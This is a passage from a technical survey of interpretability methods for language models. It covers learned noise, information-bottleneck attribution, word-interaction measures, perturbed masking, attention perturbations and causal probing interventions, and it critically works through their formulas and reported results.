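The larger experiments fit this account. In a noisy version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, information fell when the hidden states of inputs from the same class clustered together. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented tight clusters and removed the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a purely linear network and in one with a leaky version of ReLU, so saturating units are not the only cause of clustering. They conclude that the binned curves, which had been labelled as information, measured the clustering of hidden states.

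### What this means for learned noise

Learned noise measures what an observer could infer from a blurred hidden state, and λ sets the amount of blur. The LSTM and BERT don't blur their own hidden states, so the direction of a training curve may depend on λ, as it depended on the noise in the four-input example. Guan and colleagues show their curves for one setting of λ.

Their normalisation makes the measure sensitive to clustering. For small noise, σ is proportional to the standard deviation of the hidden state across sentences, divided by the hidden state's sensitivity to the word. Suppose training moves positive and negative reviews from 2 apart to 8 apart in a one-dimensional hidden state, while the spread within each class stays small and the sensitivity to each word stays the same. The standard deviation across sentences roughly quadruples, and so does every σ. The layer's measured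 information loss then rises by about two bits per embedding entry, although the hidden state reacts to each word exactly as it did before. Clustering could explain the fall in the LSTM's curve. It would not affect the normalisation by Ma and colleagues in this example, because that normalisation uses the response to a small fixed noise.

Saxe and colleagues also object to comparing architectures. They describe linear networks that compute the same function but differ in mutual information when noise is added to their hidden layers. Neither curve alone can therefore show that BERT uses its input better than the LSTM does.

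A training curve would be more convincing with measurements at several values of λ, plotted alongside the distances within and between classes. If the information falls while the classes tighten, the layer has made sentences with the same label more alike relative to the overall spread, but later layers may still be able to tell the words apart.

### Putting the noise inside the network

Information-bottleneck attribution moves the noise from the input to a hidden layer and lets the model's output determine how much of it is acceptable. Schulz and colleagues (2020) developed it for image classifiers, and Jiang and colleagues (2020) adapted it to BERT. At the chosen layer, the method replaces each entry r of the hidden state, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with

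z = mr + (1 − m)ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and m is a learned number between 0 and 1. The optimiser minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the information that z carries about r. The penalty for one entry is a KL divergence:

½[m²r² + (1 − m)² − 1 − 2 log(1 − m)]

For r = 1, this is 0 bits at m = 0, where only noise gets through. It rises to 0.64 bits at m = 0.5 and 3.2 bits at m = 0.9. The scale therefore has a true zero, unlike the entropy of learned noise.

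The two methods also measure different things. Learned noise has to leave the whole hidden state nearly unchanged, while the bottleneck only has to preserve the prediction, so the optimiser can add enough noise to hide any entry that no later layer uses. The bottleneck is harder to relate to words. In a middle layer of a Transformer, the vector at "charm" already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a high score applies to the position, not necessarily to the word there. The inserted noise isn't part of the model's normal operation either, and the penalty weight has the same role as λ in learned noise.

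### Masked language models recover the word

Information about a word can also return in later layers. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on the same data for three tasks: translation, predicting the next token, and masked language modelling (used to pretrain BERT), in which the model restores hidden or replaced tokens. At each layer, they estimated how much information the vector at a given position contains about the input token there. To do this, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted their vectors into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between cluster and token.

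In the next-token model, this information fell from layer to layer, since much of what identifies the current word is irrelevant to predicting the next one. It fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then rose again in the top two layers. A single position can regain information because attention brings it in from other positions, but a layer as a whole cannot recover what earlier layers discarded.

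The rise in information about the input token reflects the model's prediction of that token. Voita and colleagues repeated the measurement on tokens they had replaced at random, so that the input token differed from the one the model had to restore. Information about the input token now fell with depth, while information about the correct token rose. In the first measurement the two tokens were the same, so a successful prediction looked like recovered information about the input.

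Learned noise could give the opposite result at the same place. If the top layer infers a word from its neighbours, the vector there identifies the word, but changing the word's own embedding has little effect, so the learned noise on that embedding would be wide. The BERT map by Guan and colleagues could not show such a fall and rise at one position, because they joined all positions before measuring. The finding may also explain why fine-tuning changed mainly BERT's last layers. Those layers restore tokens in pretraining, which classification does not require, but nobody has tested this explanation on the published curves.

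Sorting vectors into clusters is a form of binning, so the argument of Goldfeld and colleagues applies here too, and the estimate measures how tightly the vectors of one token group together at a resolution of 10,000 clusters. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are difficult, and they checked theirs with canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely one set of vectors is a linear transformation of another. The change from one layer to the next shrank steadily in the translation model but not in the other two, as one would expect if those two first encode the context and then form a prediction. The findings also held for two language pairs, several amounts of training data and different random starting points, so they are much better supported than a map of one sentence.

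The 1,000 most frequent tokens include many stop words, which BERT discarded first in the "rare bird" sentence. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, adapted the measure to LSTM classifiers and added a random sample of words to the frequent ones. They suspected that a classifier's hidden states drift away from their input words because nothing in training rewards keeping those words. As remedies, they tried adding the masked-token task to training and penalising the distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding.

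### Removing layers from large models

If a layer discards something useful, a model might work better without it. Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) studied TALE in *TAPIOCA*. This procedure repeatedly deletes the layer whose removal most improves validation accuracy, and stops when no deletion helps. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model they had fine-tuned on mathematics. On MATH500, a test close to the fine-tuning data, no deletion improved on the full model's 87.5% accuracy. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, deleting layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. A 120-billion-parameter mathematics model also gained nothing on the familiar test, but its accuracy rose from 47% to 54% on the unfamiliar one.

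Mutual information did not account for this. To estimate how much each layer reveals about the answer, Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the answer from that layer's hidden states. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers, and deleting the layers that TALE selected raised it at the next layer. But TALE also deleted layers that had increased the information, so the measure couldn't predict which deletions would help. They also cite Skean and colleagues (2025), who used another entropy measure and found compression followed by reconstruction across the layers of language models, much like the pattern in the masked model, but this kind of compression did not predict the gains either.

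The distances between hidden states were more informative. After layer 14, the last token's hidden state was farther from those of the earlier tokens on MMLU questions than on MATH500, and deleting five layers brought the MMLU distances closer to the familiar pattern. Layer 3 typically lengthened hidden states by a factor of 1.22 on mathematics questions and 8.49 on questions about religion. The amount of information a layer discards therefore varies with the text, and a map made on film reviews may not hold for other text.

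In their most direct test, Sharma and colleagues kept layer 23 and applied a linear map to its output. A map that approximately undid the layer's effect raised accuracy on high-school mathematics from 36.0% to 37.5%, close to the 37.8% from deleting the layer. These differences are small, but random rotations reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. A rotation is reversible, so it destroys no information. It also preserves all distances between hidden states, so the σ that learned noise gives each word would be the same before and after the rotation, even though the later layers could no longer use their input.

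## Measuring relations between words

Learned noise gives each word a number, and iAdvT-Text's perturbations move a word towards one that isn't in the text, such as "better" towards "worse". Neither method shows how two words in the same sentence interact. In "the film was not good", "good" makes the review more negative because "not" reverses its effect. A single score for "good" can't express this dependence on "not".

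### Joint and separate effects

Suppose a classifier's score for "positive" is 0 when a neutral filler replaces both words, 2 with only "good", −0.5 with only "not", and −1.5 with both. The separate effects add up to 1.5, but the joint effect is −1.5. The interaction is the joint effect minus the separate effects. Writing v for the score with the listed words present, this is

I = v(not, good) − v(not) − v(good) + v(neither) = −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3

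"Good" raises the score by 2 without "not" and lowers it by 1 with "not", so the interaction is −3. If the classifier only added up a fixed score for each word, the interaction would be zero.

The measured interaction between two words depends on the scale. Suppose "good" and "funny" each add 2 to the score, with no interaction. Converted to probabilities, the scores become 0.5 with neither word, 0.88 with either one, and 0.98 with both. The interaction is then −0.28, only because a probability can't exceed one.

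The interaction also depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces a missing word. If "great" replaces "good", and the classifier gives "great" a score of 3 and "not great" a score of −1, the interaction is −1.5 + 1 − 2 + 3 = 0.5. The sign has changed although the classifier is the same, because the calculation now compares how "not" affects "good" with how it affects "great".

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested how much the baseline matters. They trained small LSTMs to recognise, without error, well-formed strings in artificial languages, so they knew which symbols the model had to relate. They then ranked the interactions in each string. Rankings that always put the correct pairs first would score 1, and random rankings about 0.5. One of their measures, the Shapley–Taylor index, averages the interaction over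 different selections of the other symbols. On nested brackets, it scored 0.58 when zero vectors replaced the missing symbols and 0.999 when brackets of the other type did.

The best baseline was different for a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Jumelet and Zuidema checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. The Shapley–Taylor index scored highest, at 0.74, with zero vectors as the baseline, and scored 0.66 to 0.70 with replacement words sampled from real text. A simpler measure, the effect of removing both words together, scored 0.76 with padding tokens but about 0.5 with sampled words. Nobody knows which relations RoBERTa uses, so we can't tell from these scores which baseline is right.

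### Polarity and the flow of information

Li and colleagues extended learned noise in DeepNLPVis, a visual tool for finding faults in text classifiers. They add the noise to a word's hidden state at a chosen layer and measure how the prediction changes. The user picks two classes, p and q, and the tool computes s = s_p/(s_p + s_q) from the model's scores for them. The effect of word i is

Δs_i = E[φ(h_i + ε_i) − s]/σ_s

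where h_i is the word's hidden state, ε_i the noise, φ the rest of the model and σ_s the standard deviation of s. The size of Δs_i measures the word's contribution, and its sign gives the polarity, the class that the word supports. If the noise lowers s, the word supports p. If it raises s, the word supports q. For short texts, the tool treats values within 0.02 of zero as neutral.

This sign is unreliable because the noise has a mean of zero. If φ is linear, the rises and falls cancel and Δs_i is zero for every word, even important ones. Otherwise, for small noise, the sign depends on φ's curvature, not its slope. Suppose "good" adds 3 to a review's score and "slow" subtracts 1, so the score is 2 and the probability of "positive" is 0.88. The logistic function flattens out near one, so noise that moves the score by a standard deviation of 1 lowers the average probability to 0.84. This happens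 whichever word receives the noise, so "slow" counts as a positive word. Real networks also curve in other ways, and the examples from Li and colleagues show both polarities within one review. Replacing the word with a baseline would still be a more direct test of which class it supports.

Two further quantities describe information between words:

c_ij = I(w_j; h_i), the information about input word j in the hidden state at position i

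e_ij = I(h_i; h′_j), the information that passes from position i to position j in the next layer, whose hidden state is h′_j

The tool groups neighbouring words into a phrase if their lists of c values are similar, and draws curves between non-adjacent words with a large e. The grouping method partly determines the result, because it considers only neighbours and starts from the previous layer's groups, which favours phrases that persist across layers.

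Neither quantity measures an interaction. If a layer adds the vector for "not" to the vector for "good" and the output depends linearly on the sum, e is large but the interaction is zero. A change of polarity is better evidence of an interaction, if the sign is reliable. In one example, "good" turns negative at layer 6 after its hidden state takes in information from "n't".

### What the experts found

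In the case studies, two experts examined a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews, an LSTM on the same reviews, and BERT on news articles from the AG News dataset. One negative review begins "if this sappy script was the best the contest received" and concludes that the rejected scripts must have been terrible. In the map for BERT, the first half of the review is positive at layer 6 because of "best" and turns negative at layer 7, where information arrives from "if". The LSTM also classified the review correctly, but seemed to rely on words such as "reject" and "bad".

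BERT may use this relation, but the map alone doesn't establish that. Computing the interaction between "if" and "best" would test it directly, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so.

The tool also helped an expert find patterns in the training data. "Dvd" counted as negative, and it occurred in 39 negative training reviews and 14 positive ones. He removed "dvd" and another such word from the data and corrected two inconsistent labels. After retraining, BERT correctly classified eight reviews it had previously misclassified. These were training reviews, so the result is little evidence that the repair helps with new text. He later added small layers to BERT, which raised accuracy from 93.23% to 93.92%. The gain was probably six sentences in the 872-sentence validation set, since both percentages match whole numbers of sentences there but not in the 1,821-sentence test set.

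Li and colleagues evaluated the tool by interviewing five experts who had also helped define its requirements. The experts needed about 25 minutes to learn it and found it informative. Li and colleagues did not compare them with people using another tool, or check the displayed relations against known ones.

### Hiding words in pairs

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, used a fixed perturbation. They hid words behind the mask token from BERT's pretraining, so there is no noise to learn, no size limit and no optimiser. To measure how "not" affects "good", they first mask "good" and record the hidden state at its position. They then mask "not" as well and record the same position again. The impact of word j on word i is the distance between the two vectors:

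f(i, j) = ‖H(x without i)_i − H(x without i and j)_i‖₂

Here H(…)_i is BERT's final vector at position i. The mask is a more natural baseline for BERT than a zero vector because BERT saw it throughout pretraining. But because "good" is hidden in both runs, f measures how much "not" helps BERT fill the gap, which is still not an interaction. A model could use "not" to fill the gap and ignore it when judging the review.

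Wu and colleagues computed the impact f for every pair of words and searched for the tree with the highest total impact. They compared these trees with dependency trees, in which linguists link each word to the word it depends on. They used similar methods to divide sentences into phrases and to link the parts of scientific abstracts. The simple baselines link each word to its neighbour or always split off the first word. The figures for phrases are F1 scores in percent, and the other figures are percentages of correct links.

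| Test | Perturbed Masking | Simple baseline | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies, short news sentences | 58.6 | 49.5 | 16.9 |
| Dependencies, multilingual treebank (English part) | 41.7 | 35.0 | 10.2 |
| Same treebank, ignoring direction | 52.1 | 39.9 | – |
| Phrases, news sentences | 42.1 | 39.8 | – |
| Parts of scientific abstracts | 34.4 | 41.5 | 6.3 |

The low scores for untrained BERT show that the architecture alone doesn't produce these trees. The simple baselines are much harder to beat than untrained BERT. Wu and colleagues concede that the dependencies they recovered are mostly simple and local, and they supplied the correct root word of each sentence in the dependency tests. For phrases, removing the search's built-in preference for English word order reduces the lead over the baseline to 1.4 points.

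They argue that BERT may have a useful syntax that differs from the one linguists use. For example, in "closed on Sunday", the tree from BERT makes "on" the head of the phrase and the reference tree makes "Sunday" the head, and both choices are defensible. They also gave the trees to a classifier that judges opinions about particular features of a product. On restaurant reviews, the classifier reached 81.21% with BERT's trees, 80.98% with trees from a conventional parser, and 81.12% with word positions and no tree. On laptop reviews, BERT's trees beat word positions by 0.76 points and were about level with the parser's.

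### Regularities of the text

Words can predict each other without any grammatical link between them. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, tested how far the two kinds of relation coincide. They used the same double masking but measured the change in the hidden word's log-probability:

log [p(word i | all other words) / p(word i | all other words except j)]

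On news text, the best trees from the larger BERT model contained 47% of the linguists' links, ignoring direction, while joining neighbouring words gives 49%. The model's trees contained 81% of the links between neighbours but only 13% of the longer ones, close to the 10% in random trees. Hoover and colleagues also tested an LSTM that was additionally trained to reconstruct syntax trees. It scored 45%, compared with 44% without that training, so explicit training in syntax barely raised the score.

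They conclude that statistical dependence, as these models estimate it, is a poor guide to grammar. Vector distance does somewhat better, with 52% on the multilingual treebank compared with 43% for log-probability, although the two figures come from different versions of BERT. Perturbed Masking thus finds words that BERT uses to fill a gap, and these are largely the nearby words that make the missing word predictable. BERT may use a regularity of the text in this way, but that doesn't show that it has learned the grammatical rule.

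Comparing pairs of words at the same distance removes the simplest of these regularities. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) did this for BERT and GPT-2, using the four-term interaction with padding tokens in place of removed words and measuring its size over the whole vector of output probabilities. Distance was the dominant factor. Among pairs at the same distance from each other and from the predicted word, those separated by fewer grammatical links tended to interact more, especially in BERT. The paper reports only the statistically significant correlations, but all of them point in this direction, which would be unlikely if grammar played no part.

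Words within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" also interacted more than average in BERT, and in GPT-2 at longer distances. In BERT, pieces of a single word interacted less than average even though they occur together very regularly, so the measure captures something other than co-occurrence. But it was computed on probabilities, so some of the interaction may come from the change of scale, as in the example of "good" and "funny". Results with a second baseline would show how much the measure depends on the padding token.

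### Comparing a word with a blank control

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, measured how much information a word carries before considering its relations. They inserted 800 words into 150 questions with fixed answers, such as a question about gender, and recorded the probabilities that Llama 3.2-1B gave to the answers. The information of word j on question i is

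I_ij = JS(y_ij, average of y_ik over all 800 words k)

where y_ij is the distribution over answers. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Averaging I_ij over the questions gives the word's score.

Cho and colleagues call the average over all words a "blank control". They considered a truly blank input but chose the average to correct for the model's bias towards particular answers. This average depends on the word list. If the model gives "male" a probability of 0.9 for "Newton" and 0.5 on average, the divergence is 0.15 bits. With more male names in the list, the average might be 0.8, and the divergence would fall to 0.014 bits with no change in the model. Their finding that famous names and rare words carry more information therefore depends on this list and these questions. The finding also held among words of exactly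 two tokens, so the larger number of tokens in longer words does not explain it.

They then placed each word in the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much its hidden state varied between them. The hidden states of words with less information generally varied more in most layers of the ten models they tested. They interpret this as evidence that low-information words absorb more from their context. The result held when they removed ungrammatical sentences.

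To measure the relation between two words, the researchers gave the model a sequence such as "Newton, he" and saved the hidden state at "he". They then inserted that state into questions about "he" alone and measured how much the answers changed. Male names changed the answers for "he" more than for "she", and nouns for people and animals changed them for "who" more than for "which". Similarly, singular nouns had a larger effect on "is" and plural nouns on "are".

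This is better evidence of a relation the model can use than a map of information flow, because the inserted hidden state changes the model's answers. The baseline is "he" with no word before it, so part of the effect could come from the presence of any earlier word. Comparing male and female names on both pronouns largely corrects for this:

[d(male, he) − d(male, she)] − [d(female, he) − d(female, she)]

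Here d is the average movement of the answers for each kind of name and pronoun. Any general effect of preceding words cancels out, as does any tendency of one pronoun to change more than the other. The remainder has the same form as the interaction between "not" and "good". This measurement used pairs separated by a comma. Repeating it in full sentences would show whether the preference holds when other words can also influence the pronoun.

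## Perturbing attention weights and hidden states

Cho and colleagues inserted hidden states that the model had computed from real text. An optimiser can instead compute new hidden states or attention weights by following a gradient. The perturbation then enters partway through the network and affects only the later layers. Looking up the nearest word makes little sense because a hidden state mixes information from the whole sentence, so researchers have to interpret the perturbation another way, such as by a probe classifier's output or a change in the model's behaviour. There may also be no sentence that produces the perturbed hidden state, in which case the later layers may behave in ways they never would on text.

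### Attention scores

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, perturbed the attention in an LSTM that reads a text in both directions. Attention gives each word a score ã_t, computed from its hidden state h_t, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

a_t = exp(ã_t) / Σ exp(ã_s)

The classifier receives the weighted average of the hidden states, Σ a_t h_t. Attention AT applies the AdvT-Text formula, r = εg/‖g‖₂, to the scores instead of the embeddings, so g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores.

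In "the film was good", suppose "good" has an attention score of 2 and the other words have scores of 0, so "good" gets a weight of 0.71. Suppose also that the hidden state of "good" alone would give a score of 3 for "positive" and the others would give 0. The weighted score for "positive" is then 2.13, a probability of 0.89. With ε = 1, the perturbation subtracts 0.87 from the attention score of "good" and adds 0.29 to each of the others. This lowers the weight of "good" to 0.44 and the probability of "positive" to 0.79.

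The perturbation has one number per word, so people can read it directly. But it can only change how much weight each hidden state gets, not what the hidden states contain. In the example, the probability can't fall below 0.5 no matter how large ε is, because no word counts as negative. This may explain why accuracy stayed almost constant when Kitada and Iyatomi raised ε to as much as 30, while the accuracy of models trained with perturbed embeddings fell.

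A one-step perturbation also overlooks words that the model ignores. The gradient for word t is

g_t = a_t(u_t − ū)

where u_t is the dot product of h_t with the gradient of the loss at the weighted average, and ū is the average of u_t under the attention weights. If a_t is close to zero, so is g_t, even if attending to the word would reverse the answer.

### A restriction that restricts nothing

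Attention iAT adapts the direction restriction of iAdvT-Text. For each word, it lists the differences between the word's attention score and all the scores in the sentence, and divides this list by its length to get a unit vector d_t. The perturbation of word t is

r_t = α_t·d_t

and the optimiser chooses the weights α to maximise the loss, subject to ‖α‖₂ ≤ ε. Kitada and Iyatomi expect this to enlarge small differences in attention.

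With these formulas, however, Attention iAT gives exactly the same perturbation as Attention AT. The gradient with respect to α_t is g_t d_t, and since every d_t has length one, the gradients for all the words together have length ‖g‖₂. One step therefore gives α_t = εg_t d_t/‖g‖₂, and

r_t = εg_t(d_t·d_t)/‖g‖₂ = εg_t/‖g‖₂

An embedding can move in many directions, so restricting those directions can change the result. An attention score, however, can only go up or down, and d_t allows both unless all the scores are equal.

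The last step in the published description instead adds the gradient with respect to α directly to the attention scores, although that gradient has a vector for each word. The code may therefore compute something the paper does not describe.

### Agreement with gradients

Kitada and Iyatomi trained models on ten datasets. Four are for classification: SST and IMDB film reviews, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, and AG News articles about world affairs or business. Four are for question answering, one based on CNN articles and three from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories. For the other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

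They measured the Pearson correlation between each word's attention weight and its gradient-based importance. Jain and Wallace had earlier reported that the two often don't match. "Random" in the table means training with random perturbations of attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | AdvT-Text | Random | Attention AT | Attention iAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
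| IMDB | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| Newsgroups | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| AG News | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.891 |
| CNN | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.784 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.714 | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.584 | 0.632 | 0.710 |
| bAbI 3 | 0.387 | 0.439 | 0.373 | 0.514 | 0.589 |
| SNLI | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.569 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
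| MultiNLI | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

Attention iAT has the highest correlation on every dataset. It also beats Attention AT on all ten, so the two programs probably differ in some way that the formulas don't show. Attention AT, whose formula is clear, beats AdvT-Text on only five.

Most of the improvement in prediction doesn't depend on the gradient. On SST, the F1 score was 79.27 with ordinary training, 81.90 with random perturbations, 81.72 with Attention AT and 82.20 with Attention iAT. But random perturbations lowered the correlation between attention and gradients on most datasets, so better predictions and closer agreement with gradients are separate effects.

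A high correlation is also weaker evidence of interpretability than it seems. Each hidden state reaches the classifier multiplied by its attention weight, so words with more attention tend to have larger gradients anyway. Kitada and Iyatomi observed that Attention AT concentrated attention on a few words. If one word dominates both measures, the Pearson correlation can be close to one however the other words rank. The bAbI stories would allow a more direct test, because each answer depends on known sentences, but the paper doesn't check whether attention falls on them.

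These results also come from models changed by training, so a cleaner attention map after Attention AT doesn't explain how the original model made its decisions.

### Whether embedding perturbations change BERT's encoding

In the 2023 study of BERT by Wu and colleagues, described in the first section, embedding perturbations raised the loss on HellaSWAG but changed the final hidden states no more than random ones did. On DREAM, a dialogue comprehension test, they changed the hidden states only slightly more than random perturbations did.

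The classifier on top of BERT receives only the hidden states, so the perturbations must have raised the loss by moving the hidden states in directions to which the classifier is sensitive. The perturbations are evidence of what information the classifier uses, but they don't show that the encoding as a whole has changed, much less that BERT now encodes two different meanings alike.

Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of whichever token changed most, so a single unimportant token could determine the result. They also averaged over the first 20% of fine-tuning, when the new classifier had only begun to learn. A useful test would be to freeze BERT, train several classifiers from different random starting points, and apply a perturbation computed against one classifier to the others. If the perturbation raises the loss of only the classifier it was computed against, it reveals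 little about BERT.

Wu and colleagues instead changed what the optimiser maximises. Their method, CreAT, looks for the perturbation within the size limit that maximises

ℓ(x + r, y) − τ·cos(h(x), h(x + r))

where h is the final hidden state and τ sets how much the change in h counts. Training BERT on ordinary adversarial perturbations lowered its accuracy on HellaSWAG from 39.4% to 36.0%, and CreAT raised it to 40.5%. On DREAM, the three figures were 63.0%, 63.8% and 66.0%. This supports the view that changing the hidden states matters for training. For probing, the added term guarantees a larger change but doesn't say which property of the sentence has changed.

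### Following a probe classifier

A probe classifier can supply that missing description. The researcher changes a hidden state until the probe's output changes, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) did this for sentence structure.

They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", where the missing word can be "was" or "were". With "were", the woman saw both the boy and the dog. With "was", the sentence joins two separate statements. The procedure has four steps:

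1. Run the sentence through the first k layers and save the hidden states z.
2. Choose one of the two structures as the target p.
3. Starting from z, change the hidden states by gradient descent on the probe's loss for p. Stop when the loss has not improved for 5,000 steps.
4. Pass the new hidden states z′ through the remaining layers and compare the predictions with the original ones.

Each probe's weights stayed fixed. Most of the probes predicted the distance between two words in the sentence's syntax tree, and another predicted each word's depth in the tree.

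When Tucker and colleagues used a three-layer distance probe, the predictions of the masked-word version of BERT changed to match the structure. On 243 sentences like the example, inserting z′ for the plural structure raised the probability of plural verbs at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, the plural structure gave a significantly larger increase than the singular one. On 60 sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet … ran", one structure favoured an adverb and the other a noun or pronoun, and the predictions again changed to match. The depth probe was also good at reading structure, but using it produced no consistent effect.

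The comparison between the two structures is the strongest part of this evidence. Any large change to a hidden state may disturb the predictions, but general damage should affect both versions about equally. However, Tucker and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to sum to one over a short list of words, only five in the first test, so their figures wouldn't show whether the perturbation had made BERT assign a higher probability to some unrelated word.

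Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. Given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", the model had to identify who was desperate. Here the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of structure did, and no probe worked consistently. They suggest that this model may not use the structure, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

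### When the model doesn't follow

A small example shows why such a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers that both encode whether the subject is singular (negative) or plural (positive). The model uses only the first to choose between "is" and "are". The probe adds the first number to three times the second, so it relies mostly on the second, which the model does not use.

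For a singular subject, the hidden state might be (−1, −1). Gradient steps against the probe move it along (1, 3), for instance to (−0.5, 0.5). The probe's score is then 1, so it classifies the subject as plural, but the model still predicts "is". This wrongly suggests that the model doesn't use grammatical number. Moving the state further, to (0.2, 2.6), makes the model predict "are", but it also puts the second coordinate far outside its usual range. In a real model, that could disturb other things too.

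Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, criticised Tucker and colleagues for setting no size limit, because the search may damage the hidden state indiscriminately. They limited the change instead. In its one-step form, their intervention applies the sign formula of Goodfellow and colleagues to the probe:

h′ = h − ε·sign(∇L), where L is the probe's loss for the new value

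(The printed formula has a plus sign, which would move the probe away from the new value.) They chose ε = 0.1 because even random changes of 0.3 did considerable damage and smaller values changed the predictions in only a few test sentences.

Davies and colleagues used 14 tasks about relations between words. In "A laser is a … which creates coherent light", BERT should predict "device", because a laser is a kind of device. For each task, they trained a probe to detect the relation, then changed the final hidden state until the probe no longer detected it. If BERT relies on the right relation, removing that relation should change its top predictions, while removing any of the other 13 should leave them the same. The "competence" score measures how closely BERT's predictions match this pattern, averaged over all 14 interventions.

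BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. Davies and colleagues compare these scores with 0.071 (1/14), the score of a model whose predictions always change. But by the same formula, a model whose predictions never changed would score 0.93 (13/14), so the score rises if the perturbations are too small to have any effect. BERT's 0.381 implies that only 33% to 41% of its top predictions stayed the same when the researchers removed an irrelevant relation. Either BERT uses many relations for every task, or the interventions change far more than their target, and the score can't show which.

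### Checking what an intervention changed

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured this collateral damage directly, using the task of choosing the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The intervention targets the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and should not change the number of "keys", the noun just before the verb.

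They trained a second set of classifiers, called validation probes, on separate sentences in which the two properties were independent. These probes read each hidden state before and after the intervention. Completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the intended new value. Selectivity measures how little its probabilities for the other property change:

selectivity = 1 − δ/m

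Here δ is the total variation distance, which for a property with two values is the change in probability, and m is the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention that does nothing has zero reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

Suppose an intervention makes the validation probe assign a probability of 0.90 to the subject being plural, but lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 0.95 to 0.60. Completeness is 0.90, selectivity is 1 − 0.35/0.95 = 0.63, and reliability is 0.74.

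The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM is the one-step method of Davies and colleagues. PGD takes many smaller steps within the same limit, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. AlterRep pushes the hidden state across the boundaries of linear classifiers. INLP and RLACE are meant to erase the property instead of reversing it.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
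|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| PGD | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| AutoAttack | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| AlterRep | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| INLP | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

A selectivity of 0.4 means that the gradient-based methods moved the other property 60% of the way to the largest possible change. Their best ε was 0.112, close to the 0.1 that Davies and colleagues had used, so unintended changes to other properties are a likely reason for the low competence scores. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

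Erasing a property works poorly by this measure, but the comparison may be unfair. Erasing number is supposed to leave a hidden state with no grammatical number, but every English noun has one, so the validation probes never saw such states in training. Canby and colleagues suggest that this explains the low completeness.

A similar doubt applies to the high scores. Changes that fool one network often fool another trained on the same task, so an intervention may fool the validation probe without changing how the model represents number. The PGD results add to this doubt, because PGD optimises against the first probe more thoroughly than FGSM does but has less effect on the validation probe. PGD may exploit peculiarities of the first probe, or FGSM may have more effect because it moves every entry by the full ε and so makes a larger change overall.

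### From hidden state to behaviour

More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb form, mainly because they were more complete. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero. A large effect is hard to interpret when selectivity is low. As Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, the behaviour may have changed because of the target property or because the intervention damaged other properties.

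The choice of layer limits the conclusion even for AlterRep. Canby and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour only in the final layer, at the position of the missing verb. BERT is about to produce that verb, whose form almost always matches the subject, so a probe trained there can't easily distinguish "the subject is plural" from "the next word is a plural verb". Reversing the information about the verb would change BERT's answer even if BERT had never represented the subject's number as such. Intervening at an earlier layer, at the position of the subject, would be better evidence.

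Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, drop the first probe altogether. Their method, HDMI, follows the gradient of the model's own preference for one word over another:

margin = score of "are" − score of "is"

At the final layer, the gradient is w_are − w_is, the difference between the vectors that the model uses to score the two words. Subtracting the score of "is" matters because moving the hidden state along w_are alone can raise the score of "is" more than that of "are". For example, if w_are is (1, 0) and w_is is (2, 0), moving one unit along w_are raises the score of "are" by 1 and that of "is" by 2.

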